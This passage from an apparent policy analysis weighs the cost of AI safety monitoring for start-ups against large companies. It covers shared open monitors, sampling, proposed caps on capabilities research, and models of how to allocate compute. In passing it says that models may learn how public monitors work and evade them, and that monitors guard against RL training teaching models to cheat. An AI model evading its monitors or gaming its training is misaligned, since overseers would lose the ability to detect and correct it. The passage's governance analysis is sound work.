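Developers can reduce this weakness by continuing to run the checks that use the least compute on everything. In the earlier example of a layered system, constant checks added 1% to the compute for monitored inference and investigations added 19%. Investigating only half the flagged cases would lower the overhead from 20% to 10.5%, and developers could still fully investigate the most alarming ones.

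### Sharing the cost of the monitor

Open or publicly funded monitors reduce the fixed cost. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge text against a policy the user writes. A developer could use one to read transcripts from a training run, although OpenAI designed them to classify content. They can't read another model's internal activity. The main weakness of an open monitor is that attackers can study it, and a model trained on public text may learn how it works. A public body could keep some of its tests secret to check whether models evade the monitor.

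Specialists that sell monitoring as a service, as in the earlier example, could also lower the fixed cost. A cloud provider has a further advantage because it already runs the chips and could offer ready-made isolation along with the monitor. But the largest providers also compete with AI developers or have invested in them. Google sells cloud computing and builds Gemini, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so a start-up would worry about secrecy just as it would if it rented a monitor from a rival. A rule could require such a provider to keep its monitoring staff and data separate from its own AI work.

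Public compute lowers the proportional cost, since developers could run their monitors on subsidised chips. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by January 1, 2027. The work is conditional on funding from the legislature, and CalCompute is still only a plan.

Even when chips are available, a developer may spend the money it saves through a subsidy on something other than safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects the way companies divide their spending between safety and performance. If a start-up would have monitored its models anyway, a $10 million monitoring subsidy frees up money that it could spend on a longer training run. The subsidy would still help the start-up compete, but it would not improve safety.

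### Cutting one start-up's burden from 30% to 9%

The start-up in the opening example has a compute budget of $100 million. Monitoring half of that compute at a 20% overhead costs $10 million, and fixed costs add $20 million, so the total burden is 30% of the budget. A free shared monitor that cut the fixed costs to $4 million would lower the burden to 14%. If the regulator also accepted sampling that halved the cost of running the monitors, the burden would fall to 9%. The table shows the effect of the same measures on larger budgets.

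| Help available | Start-up, $100 million | Challenger, $1 billion | Largest company, $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 12% | 10.2% |
| Free shared monitor | 14% | 10.4% | 10.04% |
| Shared monitor and sampling | 9% | 5.4% | 5.04% |

The shared monitor does the most to narrow the gap between the start-up and the largest company, reducing it from 19.8 percentage points to about 4. Sampling leaves that gap unchanged, but it helps the challenger more than the shared monitor does, saving it $50 million rather than $16 million. A shared monitor that cost the public $30 million a year would pay for itself once two developers used it.

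Fixed costs of $4 million allow for few staff. Staffing one post around the clock costs about $2.1 million, which leaves $1.9 million for isolating systems and fitting the monitor to the start-up's own model. If a rule required three separate teams like OpenAI's, staff alone would cost $6.5 million and the burden would be 13.4% even with sampling.

The cheaper system is also less effective. Suppose sampling lowers the share of damage prevented from 50% to 40%, while customers' losses from weaker competition fall from $10 million to $3 million. The cheaper system is worth requiring when expected damage exceeds $30 million a year (a total cost of $12 million divided by 0.4), compared with $80 million for the full system. If a start-up's models have an expected damage of between $30 million and $80 million a year, only the cheaper system is worth requiring.

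The fifth premise is therefore weak for developers that can get a shared monitor or are allowed to use sampling. It is stronger where a single failure could be catastrophic, because a regulator could not safely allow sampling there.

### Rules that divide up a company's compute

Some proposals would set percentages for how a company uses all of its compute. OpenAI set a voluntary precedent in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence, to be spent over four years. The AI Futures Project's much stricter August proposal suggested that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

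Companies would have to publish the results of research done under the safety share and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that passed off other research as safety work would therefore be giving it to competitors. The project suggested a pilot with a minimum share of between 5% and 20%. For a company with $10 billion of compute, even 5% would fund $500 million of published research a year. If some of that went into monitors, small developers could get the shared tools they need without public spending.

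In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a different combination, pairing verified disclosure with a cap on capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). A company would use the job log described earlier to convert its chip hours into a common unit and decide which jobs counted as capabilities research. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 other projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first add the disclosure to the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, then move it to a channel that carries real legal liability.

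They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that nobody had adopted the cap by early December, although Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to serving customers.

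Even a rule that required only monitoring might need some of this compute accounting. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise switch off its monitors on chips that auditors don't know about. Proper accounts would be another fixed cost. They might be simpler for a start-up that rents all its chips from one provider, since the provider's bill would show the total. Large companies have more work to do. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload, according to its stock-market filing.

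Leicht thinks such limits would be fairly easy to game because much depends on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Dean and Larsen likewise count any compute that has some positive effect on capabilities.

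Such a broad definition might include monitors of RL training. A monitor that stops a model from learning to cheat makes the finished model better, so an auditor could count the monitor's compute towards the cap. If half of a company's capabilities research were monitored inference and the overhead were 20%, monitors would use about 1.4 of the 15 percentage points. The company could then do more research by monitoring less. A cap should therefore explicitly exclude compute used for monitoring.

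### Whether customers or research should pay

If a rule requires more compute for safety, a company can take it from serving customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options. Gan models one company that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. As in Gan's model of the race, the company reaches the most advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

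A regulator tries to minimise that chance while limiting what customers lose. In the main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of the compute that serves them, so their share can fall to

0.45 × (1 − 0.115)² = 0.352

or 35.2%. Safety research then gets 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects every later model.

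Taking safety compute from capabilities research also slows progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for the finished model and for the chips that its completion will free. If less than 63.5% of compute will serve customers once the model is finished, taking some of the safety compute from research harms them less for the same reduction in risk. If the share will be higher, the delay harms them more, and it is better to take the compute from customers now.

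Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how much compute already goes to research. Once research takes more than 64%, cutting it is the better choice, however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research, but notes that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

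Gan's model concerns safety research, which produces lasting knowledge. A monitor mostly protects the run it is watching, so the case for doing more at the start does not apply to monitoring. The model also leaves out rivals. In Gan's separate model of the race, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% leads them to raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. Real companies need revenue and would not go that far, but a minimum for safety without a limit on research could still mainly reduce the share left for customers.

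### A uniform percentage and a company with few customers

A small developer may use too little compute serving customers to divert much of it to safety. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai used $183 million of compute for research and development in the first half of 2025 and $9 million to serve customers. Moving a tenth of its compute to safety would take $19 million, twice what it used for customers. Nearly all of that would have to come from research, which would slow the company's attempt to catch up.

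A cap on research would be even harder. The table shows how a 15% cap would have affected three companies if all their research and development had counted as capabilities research and their total compute had stayed the same. An American rule might not cover Z.ai or MiniMax, but they are among the few smaller developers with public accounts.

| Company and period | Research share of compute | Cut in research under a 15% cap |
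|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 75% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 79% | 81% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 95% | 84% |

Although the cuts look similar, Anthropic could use the freed chips to serve customers and earn more, while Z.ai would first have to find the customers. Under a 15% cap, each dollar of research compute requires $5.67 of compute for other purposes, so Z.ai would have needed more than $1 billion of other compute to keep its research at $183 million. Under the August proposal's 70% minimum for customers, Z.ai's $9 million of customer compute would have limited its total compute to $13 million, leaving about $640,000 for capabilities research.

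A uniform percentage therefore means that a company must have an established business before it can do research. Incumbents built their businesses before any such rule existed, so this requirement would be a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition as well as Bain's. A 20% monitoring overhead has no comparable effect, because a company without customers can still meet it.

The AI Futures Project aims its rules at frontier companies, and Dean and Larsen discuss how to limit a slowdown to those companies. This requires a test for which companies are at the frontier and a way to stop them from moving research to exempt companies. Under the August proposal, for example, covered companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. Small firms that sell such data to the largest developers would then lose those customers, even though the small firms would be exempt from the cap.

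A fixed allowance would avoid a sudden jump in requirements at a size threshold. A regulator could let each company use $1 billion of compute a year for capabilities research, or 15% of its total if that is more. A challenger with a compute budget of $1 billion or less could then use all of it for research, while a company with $10 billion could use only $1.5 billion. However, the challenger would catch up quickly and could reach the frontier with far less experience of controlling dangerous models. The allowance should shrink or end once a company's models reach the capability that worries the regulator, and the company should have working monitors by then.
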